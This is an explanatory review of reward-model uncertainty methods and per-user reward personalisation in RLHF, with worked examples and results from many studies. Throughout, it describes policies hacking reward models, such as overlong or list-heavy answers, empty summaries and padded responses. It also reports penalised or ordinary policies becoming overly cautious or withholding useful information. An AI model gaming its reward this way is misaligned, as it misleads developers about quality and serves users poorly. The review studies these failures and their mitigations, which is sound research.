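Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so each head can learn a different constant from the same comparisons. Suppose one head scores two responses at 5 and 4 while another scores them at −3 and −4. Both heads predict a 73% preference for the first response, but the standard deviation of each response's score across the heads is 5.7. Taking the lowest score across heads would not help either, since it would always come from the second head.

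Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small multiple of

(r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

to the loss. This pushes the two scores in each pair towards opposite values. Both heads in the example would then give about 0.5 and −0.5, and the deviation would fall to about zero. RewardUQ uses the same term for its ensembles and notes that developers often overlook the problem.

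A Bayesian head has a related weakness. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out of z⁺ − z⁻, so comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about their weights. That uncertainty still adds to u for a single response, even though it is irrelevant to which response people prefer.

### RewardUQ's comparison

The ETH researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a dataset from Skywork's developers (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). Some of the models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from versions of Qwen 3 that Skywork's developers had already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million pairs. The researchers tested every model on RewardBench.

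A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses did not overlap. This divides the test pairs into four groups, as in this invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 5 | 20 |

A useful reward model is often confident when it is correct and rarely when it is wrong. The researchers combined the two aims in a ranking score:

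confident correct / (correct + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × correct)

where each term is a share of all pairs. The example gives 0.40/0.80 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.375. A model with the same 75% accuracy that was confident about every pair would get 0.31. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.2, however, the second model would win by 0.50 to 0.35, so the ranking of methods depends partly on this choice.

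The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads both rely on a fixed description of the text, and they did much better when that description came from a model already tuned for reward modelling. When it came from plain Qwen 3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model itself. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

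Better starting models raised pairwise accuracy as well as the share of confident correct predictions, so part of their advantage has little to do with uncertainty. The calibration results are also of limited value, because the measure penalises a probability bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it. Errors were usually small, but a model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have none.

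RewardUQ did not train any policies against the reward models it compared, so as to assess the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. Its test pairs are also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of responses. A method that assigns high uncertainty to a reward model's mistakes on RewardBench might not do so for the mistakes a policy learns to exploit.

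### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The usual way to use these estimates is to lower the reward of uncertain responses. Suppose three heads score two responses:

| Response | Head scores | Mean | Deviation | Mean minus one deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A has the higher mean score. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean reverses the order, as does ranking by the lowest score. Some developers subtract a multiple of the variance instead, which reverses the order only if the multiple is large enough. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so the right multiple depends on the scale of the scores.

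Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that these rules are closely related. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of a response's reward downwards but pays for every departure from the original distribution. The worst the adversary can do is

−τ × ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

where τ sets the price. When τ is very large, the result is the mean, and as τ approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. For a normal distribution it is exactly

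mean − variance / (2τ)

With τ = 1, the first formula gives 1.69 for A and 1.80 for B, so B ranks first. With τ = 0.1, the first formula gives 1.11 for A, but the formula for a normal distribution gives −3, far below the score from any head. The normal approximation is therefore unsafe when τ is small.

Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL penalty's constant for τ, so that developers have one less setting to tune. They also point out that a five-member ensemble estimates the variance with a relative error of about 71%. Best-of-n sampling will therefore tend to pick responses whose variance is underestimated. The paper is theoretical, and its mathematics alone does not justify caution. A different starting assumption, also in the paper, leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, which gives uncertain responses a bonus.

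### The first tests, with a simulated gold reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, applied these penalties to Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, instead of human judges, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

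Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Its members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score in the ensemble prevented overoptimisation, as did penalising variance between the members' scores. Averaging the scores also prevented it with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually declined.

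Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules only reduced it. Combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, they eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was lower. Gains from enlarging the ensemble levelled off at four or five members.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance between the ensemble members' scores during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the idea that a policy trained without the penalty drifts towards responses that only some members score too highly.

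The experiment also casts doubt on the setting Hahami and colleagues propose. With a KL penalty of 0.01, their formula would multiply the variance by 50, whereas Coste and colleagues had kept the variance under control with a multiplier of 0.1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two constants need not be equal, and this case suggests that developers will still have to tune the penalty.

Another reward model scored the main results, and no people rated the responses. The reversed labels also imitate inconsistent judgement, not differences in taste.

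### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were TL;DR, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and news summarisation, for which the reward models learned from labels on factual consistency with the article instead of preferences.

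The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. On TL;DR, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. However, when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. When one model chose a response, models from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than models from other runs did. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model thus tend to overrate the same responses.

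The researchers compared ensembles whose five members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. The table gives win rates against the original policy in best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, using the largest reward models and averaging their scores:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

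The researchers judged these comparisons with a larger reward model, T5-XXL. Because it was trained on the same human labels as the smaller models and might share their errors, they also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to choose between responses. PaLM 2's choices confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining on TL;DR. On the helpfulness task, they favoured both kinds of ensemble over single models, but the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant. They also showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's scores did.

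The penalty contributed little to these gains. Averaging the scores usually did as well as subtracting a deviation, and taking the lowest score did worse. Cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only with smaller reward models on TL;DR. This may partly explain why they helped so much in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where the main results came from models with 44 million parameters.

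Some failures persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward came from human preferences, and policies trained for factual consistency wrote short summaries that left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these patterns, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

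A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each member's errors have a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. For K members,

variance of the average's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

expected variance between members = 1 − ρ

With five members and a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 0.92, but the members differ by only 0.45. With 100 members, the typical error would still be 0.90. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges on the one that best fits the members' shared bias.

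Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. They expect dropout to have the same weakness. For example, if longer answers usually won in training, every ensemble member may extend that pattern to lengths no annotator saw. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing new pairs to label by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected the cause was the pretrained model that the ensemble members shared.

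Ensembles need less compute when their members share a base model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model reached about the same gold score in PPO as three complete reward models, and both ensembles beat a single reward model. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The complete models were all of the same type and probably shared their pretraining, so this result does not contradict Eisenstein and colleagues.

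### Later penalties and who judged them

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their reward model learns from HelpSteer2's ratings of several qualities and predicts a mean and a variance for each. They sum the variances to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and use the largest gap between the rewards from an ensemble of three such models to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

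In one experiment, a policy generated responses to 8,000 prompts per round, and the reward model turned them into pairs for DPO. Training on all the pairs made the policy worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty made it better than a policy trained with a reward model designed to match it. The main results do not include a run on a random half, so they don't show how much of the gain came from selecting pairs by uncertainty.

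With PPO, Lou and colleagues penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons with the original model. The penalty raised the win rate at all three thresholds tested, with the largest gain at the loosest. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. These runs used a single reward model, so the penalty was based on the predicted variance of people's ratings. Lou and colleagues argue that high uncertainty makes a reward unreliable, whether it comes from variation in ratings or from a lack of knowledge. They found that the predicted variance was larger on arithmetic, their example of unfamiliar material, so it partly reflects a lack of knowledge.

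In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also predict a mean and a standard deviation, but they measure uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. They subtract a multiple of the average overlap from the reward. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the penalty, the win rate rose for longer and reached a higher peak than with the ordinary model or ensembles of five.

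Overlap is an odd measure of uncertainty here. If two distributions have standard deviations of 1 and means that differ by d, their overlap is e^(−d²/8), which falls from 1 when the means are equal to 0.14 when they differ by 4. A response with a mistakenly high score therefore looks more certain than an ordinary one, at least until the policy produces many others like it. The improvement in win rate shows that the penalty can still help, but it doesn't show that the penalty works by detecting errors.

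Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, address a problem in GRPO, which compares each response's reward with its group's average. In their example, a padded answer to a request for a brief tip gets a reward of 20, while a good answer gets 8. The padded answer raises the average to 9, so training discourages the good one. Their reward model predicts a range for each reward, and their method reduces the influence of responses with wide ranges.

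The experiments test only how well the model predicts ratings in three existing datasets, although the abstract reports less reward hacking. On the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges, the model explained a 0.543 share of the variance on HelpSteer, compared with 0.527 for the best earlier method, and 0.794 compared with 0.770 on UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues leave full tests with reinforcement learning to future work and warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to calibrate them.

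For the same group comparison, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead calculates how far the reward head's weights would have to move before a response changed from better than its group's average to worse. This distance is the response's advantage over the average, divided by how far its features lie from the group's average features. Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, so the measure does not need centring. A Bayesian version would use the Laplace approximation to estimate the probability of such a change.

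A penalty can also target unfamiliar responses directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a second network learns to predict internal features of the reward model, and a large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar. Subtracting this error from the reward made best-of-n sampling more robust on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The evaluation checked responses against known correct answers, which avoids bias from a judge but limits the evidence to questions on which people have little reason to disagree.

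*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data increased reward hacking when reasoning models later learned from new responses. However, the later stage maximised the mean score of an ensemble, so the result does not show whether the same would happen if the reward included a penalty for uncertainty.

The table lists who or what scored the main results. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

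| Study | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Use | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five random seeds | Best-of-n, PPO | Gold reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five seeds, with shared or separate pretraining | Best-of-n, PPO | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
| *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | Three heads | PPO | Gold reward model |
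| Lou and colleagues | Predicted variance of ratings; gaps between three models | Best-of-n, DPO, PPO | GPT-4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Overlap of predicted rewards | Reinforcement learning | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Predicted range of ratings | No policy training | Existing ratings |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Unfamiliarity | Best-of-n | Correct maths answers |

### When the penalty falls on disagreement

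A penalty for lack of data should shrink as data accumulate, but one based on the spread of people's opinions never will. Suppose a reward model has perfectly learned the utilities in the college example, where 20% of users gained 10 from the information about grants and the rest gained 1 from its omission:

| Response | Average utility | Standard deviation across people | After subtracting the deviation |
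|---|---|---|---|
| Include the information | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Omit it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The penalty makes the chatbot withhold information that has the higher average value, because the information matters much more to some people than to others. With an epistemic penalty, the chatbot would include the information if the averages came from the ratings of 400 randomly chosen users. The standard errors would then be 0.2 and 0.02, and subtracting them would leave 1.8 and 0.78.

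The same thing can happen to any legitimate response that divides people, such as a frank opinion, a joke or a very detailed answer. A policy trained this way would favour responses that nobody minds much, even when many people would prefer something else.

Several of these methods could have this effect. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, their measure of uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. They count this as a success because it shows that the model recognises inconsistent labels. But a population split evenly between two firm preferences produces the same labels, so its favourite responses would get the largest penalties. The ranges that Pan and colleagues predict have a similar problem, because they describe how ratings vary among similar responses, and more data does not remove that variation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting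 for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) deliberately combines epistemic and preference uncertainty and reduces the reward for both.

Ensembles are safer in principle. As RewardUQ explains, the standard Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as randomness in the labels, so differences between ensemble members reflect only uncertainty about the reward. With enough data, every member would predict 50% for an evenly divided pair, leaving no differences between members to penalise. With limited data, contested responses may still receive larger penalties than uncontested ones with the same number of labels, since Coste and colleagues found that noisy labels made the members disagree more from the start.

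Avoiding divisive responses can still be a reasonable choice. In the helpful-harmless experiment, scoring by the low end of the distribution reduced the preference for harmful answers. But a developer who does this is deciding whose objections should count most, as with the worst-group rule, and has to defend the decision on those grounds rather than as a correction for missing data.

The experiments on overoptimisation provide little evidence of how often penalties suppress legitimate responses. A gold reward model gives each response one score, and a judge such as GPT-4 picks one winner, so neither method can detect when a policy has stopped giving answers that a large minority wanted. Sun and colleagues show examples in which the ordinary policy became excessively cautious while the penalised one answered normally, the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty suppressed legitimate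 responses. To measure the effect, researchers could train policies with and without the penalty on prompts with known vote splits, then ask people from each side to compare the results.

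## Fitting a reward to each user: latent variables, prototypes and shared bases

Subtracting uncertainty from a score still leaves everyone with the same reward. If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can also learn how rewards differ between people. Most methods learn a few reward functions from everybody's choices and then describe each user by the weight that user gives to each function:

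reward for user u = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. All users share the functions R₁ to R_K, but each user u has their own weights w₁ to w_K. If everyone has the same weights, the result is a global reward model. To add a new user, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only K weights from a few of that user's choices.

### Why a separate reward model for each user fails

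A developer could train a complete reward model for each user, using only that user's choices. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 features and a user has made 20 comparisons. With so many more weights than comparisons, some set of weights will almost always fit all 20 choices, even if the user picked at random. A perfect fit is therefore little evidence that the model has learned anything about the user.

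Each comparison provides information about only one direction in feature space, the difference between the two responses. With 20 comparisons, training with the usual penalty on large weights combines those 20 directions and leaves the weights at zero in the other 4,076. If the features were independent and equally important, even the best combination would have a correlation of only √(20/4096) ≈ 0.07 with the user's true reward and would predict about 52% of new choices correctly. Using 50 comparisons would raise this to only 54%.

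Real features overlap, so a real model would do better than this. Even so, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* found that separate models needed about 25 times as many answers per simulated user as a method with shared rewards. With six shared rewards, 20 comparisons are enough to cover every direction several times.

### Encoding a user's past choices

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) describes each user by a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that stands for the user's hidden context. An encoder network takes several of the user's labelled pairs and outputs a normal distribution over z. A second network takes z and a new response and outputs a reward r(y, z). This network can combine z with the text in any way, so VPL is more flexible than a weighted sum.

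Both networks learn together by maximising

average of ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed starting distribution that is the same for every user. The first term is higher when z helps to predict the user's choices. The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from p. If z were a single number and p a standard normal distribution, an encoder output with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would cost 0.82 nats. The encoder therefore benefits from a specific description of a user only if it improves the predictions enough to cover this cost.

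When Poddar and colleagues reversed half of the answers given to the encoder, which made the answers uninformative, VPL's accuracy fell to the level of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With a quarter reversed, VPL still did better.

When the researchers trained policies in simulated robotics tasks, different values of the latent variable z produced rewards of very different sizes, which caused problems. They replaced each reward with the average predicted probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This average is a Borda count for one user, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

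VPL needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder computes z directly from the user's answers. But the encoder may not make good use of additional answers. In a test on simulated users in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, VPL scored 78% with 5 answers and 80% with both 10 and 20.

### Mixing prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of K prototypes, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. In one version, PAL-A, each user has an ideal point, and responses score higher the closer they are to it:

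reward = −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖², where a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

All users share the network f and the prototypes p₁ to p_K. Suppose the only feature is the amount of detail, f leaves it unchanged, and there are two prototypes, at 0 and 10. A user with equal weights has an ideal point of 5. This user prefers a response with 6 units of detail to one with 2 or 10, because their squared distances from the ideal point are 1, 9 and 25. A single weight on detail could not represent this preference, because it would always favour more detail or always favour less.

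In the other version, PAL-B, the prototypes are functions of the prompt:

reward = f(y) · (w₁g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x))

The same user can therefore look for different qualities in a recipe and in a legal explanation. Multiplying out the brackets gives the weighted sum at the start of this section, with f(y) · g_k(x) as the k-th shared reward.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the number of comparisons each user must make can grow with the number of prototypes, K, instead of the number of features, D. The proof covers PAL-A with a linear f. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the excess error is

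√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

for N users who each make m comparisons. With enough users it approaches √(K/m). But "enough" means on the order of D² users, which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. With PRISM's 1,500 participants, the D² term, the cost of learning what users share, would be far larger than the part that depends on the prototypes. The bound is only an upper limit, so fewer users may be enough in practice, but it does not guarantee that a dataset of PRISM's size is large enough.

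### Opposite tastes and the sign of a weight

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the weighted sum directly. An existing reward model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and one shared matrix converts these into K rewards. As in PAL, each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged first within each user so that people with many comparisons do not dominate. For a new user, training adjusts only that user's weights.

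The restriction on the weights matters when people have opposite tastes. Suppose Ana always prefers the long answer and Ben always prefers the short one. A shared reward R for detail gives the long answer 1 and the short answer −1.

With only one shared reward, LoRe must give both users a weight of 1, because a single weight that has to sum to one can only be 1. Ana and Ben then have the same reward function. The loss is lowest when R gives both answers the same score, which predicts 50% for everyone. If weights can be negative, Ana can have a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of −1, so one shared reward is enough. LoRe can achieve the same result with a second shared reward equal to −R:

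| Shared rewards | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Chance that Ana picks the long answer | Chance that Ben picks the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, LoRe | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One, signed weights | 1 | −1 | 88% | 12% |
| Two (R and −R), LoRe | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 88% | 12% |

Eldagla and colleagues observed this pattern with 60 simulated users whose tastes often conflicted. With one shared reward, LoRe's accuracy was 50.9%, while their method, which allows negative weights, reached 89.0%. With two shared rewards, LoRe reached 88.8%.

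LoRe's restriction therefore matters little once there are several shared rewards. K + 1 suitably chosen rewards with LoRe's weights can represent any population that K rewards with signed weights can, as long as the signed weights are bounded.

The restriction also has a benefit, because a handful of unusual choices cannot push a new user's reward outside the range spanned by the shared rewards. But the model also cannot represent someone whose tastes lie outside that range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for PAL's prototypes.

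### Factorising a table of users and pairs

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allows negative weights. It starts from a table with one row for each user and one column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if the user preferred the second, and most entries are missing. The model for the probability in each cell is

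P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · (R(A) − R(B)))

where R(A) is the list of K shared rewards for response A. With 1,500 users, 3,000 pairs and K = 6, there are 4.5 million cells. Describing every row and every column by six numbers takes only 27,000 numbers. PReF also trains a neural network to compute the shared rewards from the text, so that it can score responses that were not in the table.

Training the users' weights and the shared rewards together is unstable, because the best value of each depends on the other. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, which approximates a table by a few underlying patterns, and then improves the fit by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss.

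Several combinations of weights and shared rewards still give identical predictions. For example, doubling every user's weights and halving the shared rewards leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore penalizes large user weights. Without the penalty or the special starting point, results varied more between training runs.

For a new user, PReF also chooses which questions to ask. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the answers so far have revealed about each weight, and it looks for the pair with the largest value of

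√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where d = R(A) − R(B)

This is the formula that a Bayesian linear head uses for the uncertainty of a score, applied here to the difference between two responses. Suppose a user has answered five questions about detail and none about formality. If H starts at 1 for each weight and every answer adds 0.25, it is now 2.25 for detail and 1 for formality. The uncertainty is 0.67 for a pair that differs by one unit in detail and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in formality, so the next question should compare a formal answer with an informal one. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Poddar and colleagues also used VPL to choose questions and needed half as many in a simulated control task.

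PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs, so its PRISM experiment relied on simulated choices.

### Results with simulated and real users

The table compares the accuracy of three methods with that of a global model trained on the same choices. The global model was a Bradley-Terry reward model in the VPL and LoRe experiments and a policy trained with DPO in the PAL experiments.

| Method and dataset | Number of users | Source of their choices | Global model | Per-user method |
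|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, UltraFeedback | 2 | Simulated: helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VPL, UltraFeedback | 4 | Simulated: one of four qualities | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| PAL, TL;DR, users in training | 10 | Simulated: longer or shorter summary | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| PAL, TL;DR, new users | 31 | Simulated: longer or shorter summary | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 2,000 | Simulated: mixtures of ten reward models | 86.4% | 93.8% |
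| LoRe, TL;DR | 40 | Real | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| LoRe, PRISM | 1,286 | Real | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The largest gains come from users whom the researchers designed to disagree. Suppose a global model always predicts the majority's choice, and a share m of users would choose differently on a share s of the pairs. If everyone contributes equally, knowing each user's taste can raise accuracy by at most

s × m

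In the two-user VPL test, the users were equally common (m = 0.5) and disagreed on every pair (s = 1), so a method could gain up to 50 percentage points. If 20% of users differed from the majority on 20% of pairs, no method could gain more than 4 points.

PAL's summarisation test is similar. It uses data from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), whose researchers kept the ten TL;DR workers with the most labels and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. A model that can measure length needs only one past choice to predict all of a worker's other choices. When those researchers trained a policy on these labels, it wrote empty summaries for the three workers who preferred shorter ones. Empty summaries are optimal under the simulated rule, but hardly anyone who likes short summaries would want them.

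PAL gained 34 points for the ten workers, more than the formula's maximum of 30 for a 30% minority. Either the three minority workers supplied more than 30% of the comparisons, or the DPO policy had not fully learned the majority's rule.

Chen and colleagues also report that PAL was 36 points more accurate for new users than the best earlier method, which came from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. PAL received ten choices from each new user, while the earlier method gives every unknown user the same generic description. Most of the gap therefore reflects whether a method had any information about the user, and it is little evidence of which method uses that information better.

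The gains were much smaller on the workers' original choices in TL;DR. With 150 comparisons from each of 20 training users and 50 from each of 20 new users, LoRe beat the global reward model by 2.8 points. With 100 comparisons per training user, it led by 5.6 points. Going from 100 to 150 raised the global model's accuracy by 3.7 points and LoRe's by 0.9, so some of the 5.6-point lead probably came from the global model having too little data.

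PRISM appears to be an exception, with a gain of 8.5 points from only about four training examples per user. However, Eldagla and colleagues have since corrected LoRe's published accuracies downwards.

LoRe has an advantage on PersonalLLM because each simulated user's scores are a weighted mix of ten reward models, the same structure LoRe uses. Bose and colleagues also paired each user's highest-scored response with their lowest-scored one, which left out close decisions. LoRe led by 7.4 points when each user followed roughly one of the ten models, and by 2.8 points when users' weights were more even.

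Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between generated images. It predicted 70.5% of them, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. However, they report that PAL could beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, which makes it a global reward model. They suspect the dataset contains little real disagreement, partly because strict instructions led annotators to judge by the same criteria.

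PReF's main simulation had 84 users, each with two traits such as a preference for concise or informal replies. With 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. (These figures are labelled AUROC in the paper's text but win rates in the table's caption.) The simulation suits PReF because each user combines a few traits that many users share.

After making 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred PReF's personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The volunteers did not see answers personalised for somebody else, so the test cannot separate the effect of fitting the individual from a general improvement in the answers.

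### Writing out a user's criteria before scoring

The per-user part of a reward model can also be text. *P-GenRM* presents a language model that reads some of a user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. For each new prompt, it writes a short description of what the user probably wants, lists weighted criteria, and scores the responses against them. If practical advice has a weight of 60% and brevity 40%, a response that scores 8 on the first and 5 on the second gets 6.8. Because the model writes new criteria for each prompt, it can favor a brief answer when the user is driving and an expressive one when the same user is chatting casually.

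Training has three stages. The model first imitates a filtered set of evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. It then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

0.5 × coverage of the user's criteria + 1 × correct choice

A judge model rates the coverage from 0 to 1, using preferences that the user stated or that the researchers generated. The second term is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score. The last stage adds more difficult pairs and drops the coverage term.

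The researchers tested P-GenRM on PersonalRewardBench, the filtered benchmark that includes 723 PRISM participants. With 8 billion parameters, P-GenRM reached 65.3% on the PRISM part. The strongest baseline there was a global Bradley-Terry reward model at 63.3%, ahead of VPL (58.3%) and PAL (56.7%). On the Chatbot Arena part, P-GenRM reached 72.7%, compared with 67.2% for the global model and 69.8% for the best personalised baseline, which adds a written description of the user to a fine-tuned reward model.

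Because the model writes a new evaluation each time, a developer can spend more computation at test time by generating several and averaging the scores. P-GenRM can also evaluate the responses using the histories of similar users. To find them, it groups users into 50 prototypes based on their inferred preferences and looks for the closest matches within the user's group. The final score is

average score from the user's own history + average score from similar users' histories

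| Evaluations of each response | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user's history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the user's history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user's history, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the user's history, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The standard errors are about 1.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM. Using 16 evaluations from the user's history and 8 from similar users raised accuracy by about 3 points on both datasets. But 32 evaluations from the user's own history did almost as well, so the main advantage of consulting similar users was needing 24 evaluations instead of 32. Going from 8 similar users to 16 removed the gain. The formula weights the two averages equally however many evaluations each contains, so the gain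 probably disappeared because the additional users were less similar.

The experiments do not include a control model trained the same way but without user history, so some of P-GenRM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model may come from reasoning in writing before scoring, which could also help a global reward model. The closest substitute is the last row of the table. On PRISM, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with only similar users' histories than with one evaluation based on the user's own. This suggests that the model uses information about the individual, though the drop could also occur because another person's history is more misleading than none.

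## Retesting per-user rewards on PRISM and Community Alignment

A per-user reward model that beats a global one usually differs from it in other ways. P-GenRM, for example, generates written reasoning before it scores a response, while the Bradley-Terry model it beat does not. A more direct test of personalization is to fit one model, remove only its personal part and measure how much accuracy it loses. Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on Community Alignment and found no measurable loss.

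### Splitting shared weights from personal ones

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), scores a response with a weighted sum of shared rewards, as LoRe does, but splits each user's weights into two parts:

weights of user u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the population term w̄, and each user u has their own deviation δ_u. The two terms have separate penalties on large values, so a developer can keep the deviations small without also shrinking the population term. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a global reward model.

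Suppose there are two shared rewards, for detail and warmth. The population's weights are 1 and 0.5, and one user's deviation is −0.4 and +0.2, which gives that user weights of 0.6 and 0.7. If response A has one more unit of detail than B and one less of warmth, A scores 0.5 higher under the population's weights, but B scores 0.1 higher under this user's. Eldagla and colleagues measured the personal part by pairwise accuracy, which changes only when a deviation reverses a prediction like this. Their test could therefore miss deviations that improve the predicted probabilities by widening or narrowing the gap between two responses without changing their order.

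### Removing the deviations

The researchers sampled 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator, and held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with fixed weights turned each response into 4,096 features. This base model without further training predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and RBD predicted 67.0%.

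Essentially all of the three-point gain came from the population term rather than from personalisation. When the researchers set every user's deviation to zero, accuracy changed by only −0.07 ± 0.19 points. LoRe, refitted to the same data, scored 3.2 points below the base model. It predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of the test pairs, a sign that it had memorised the training data.

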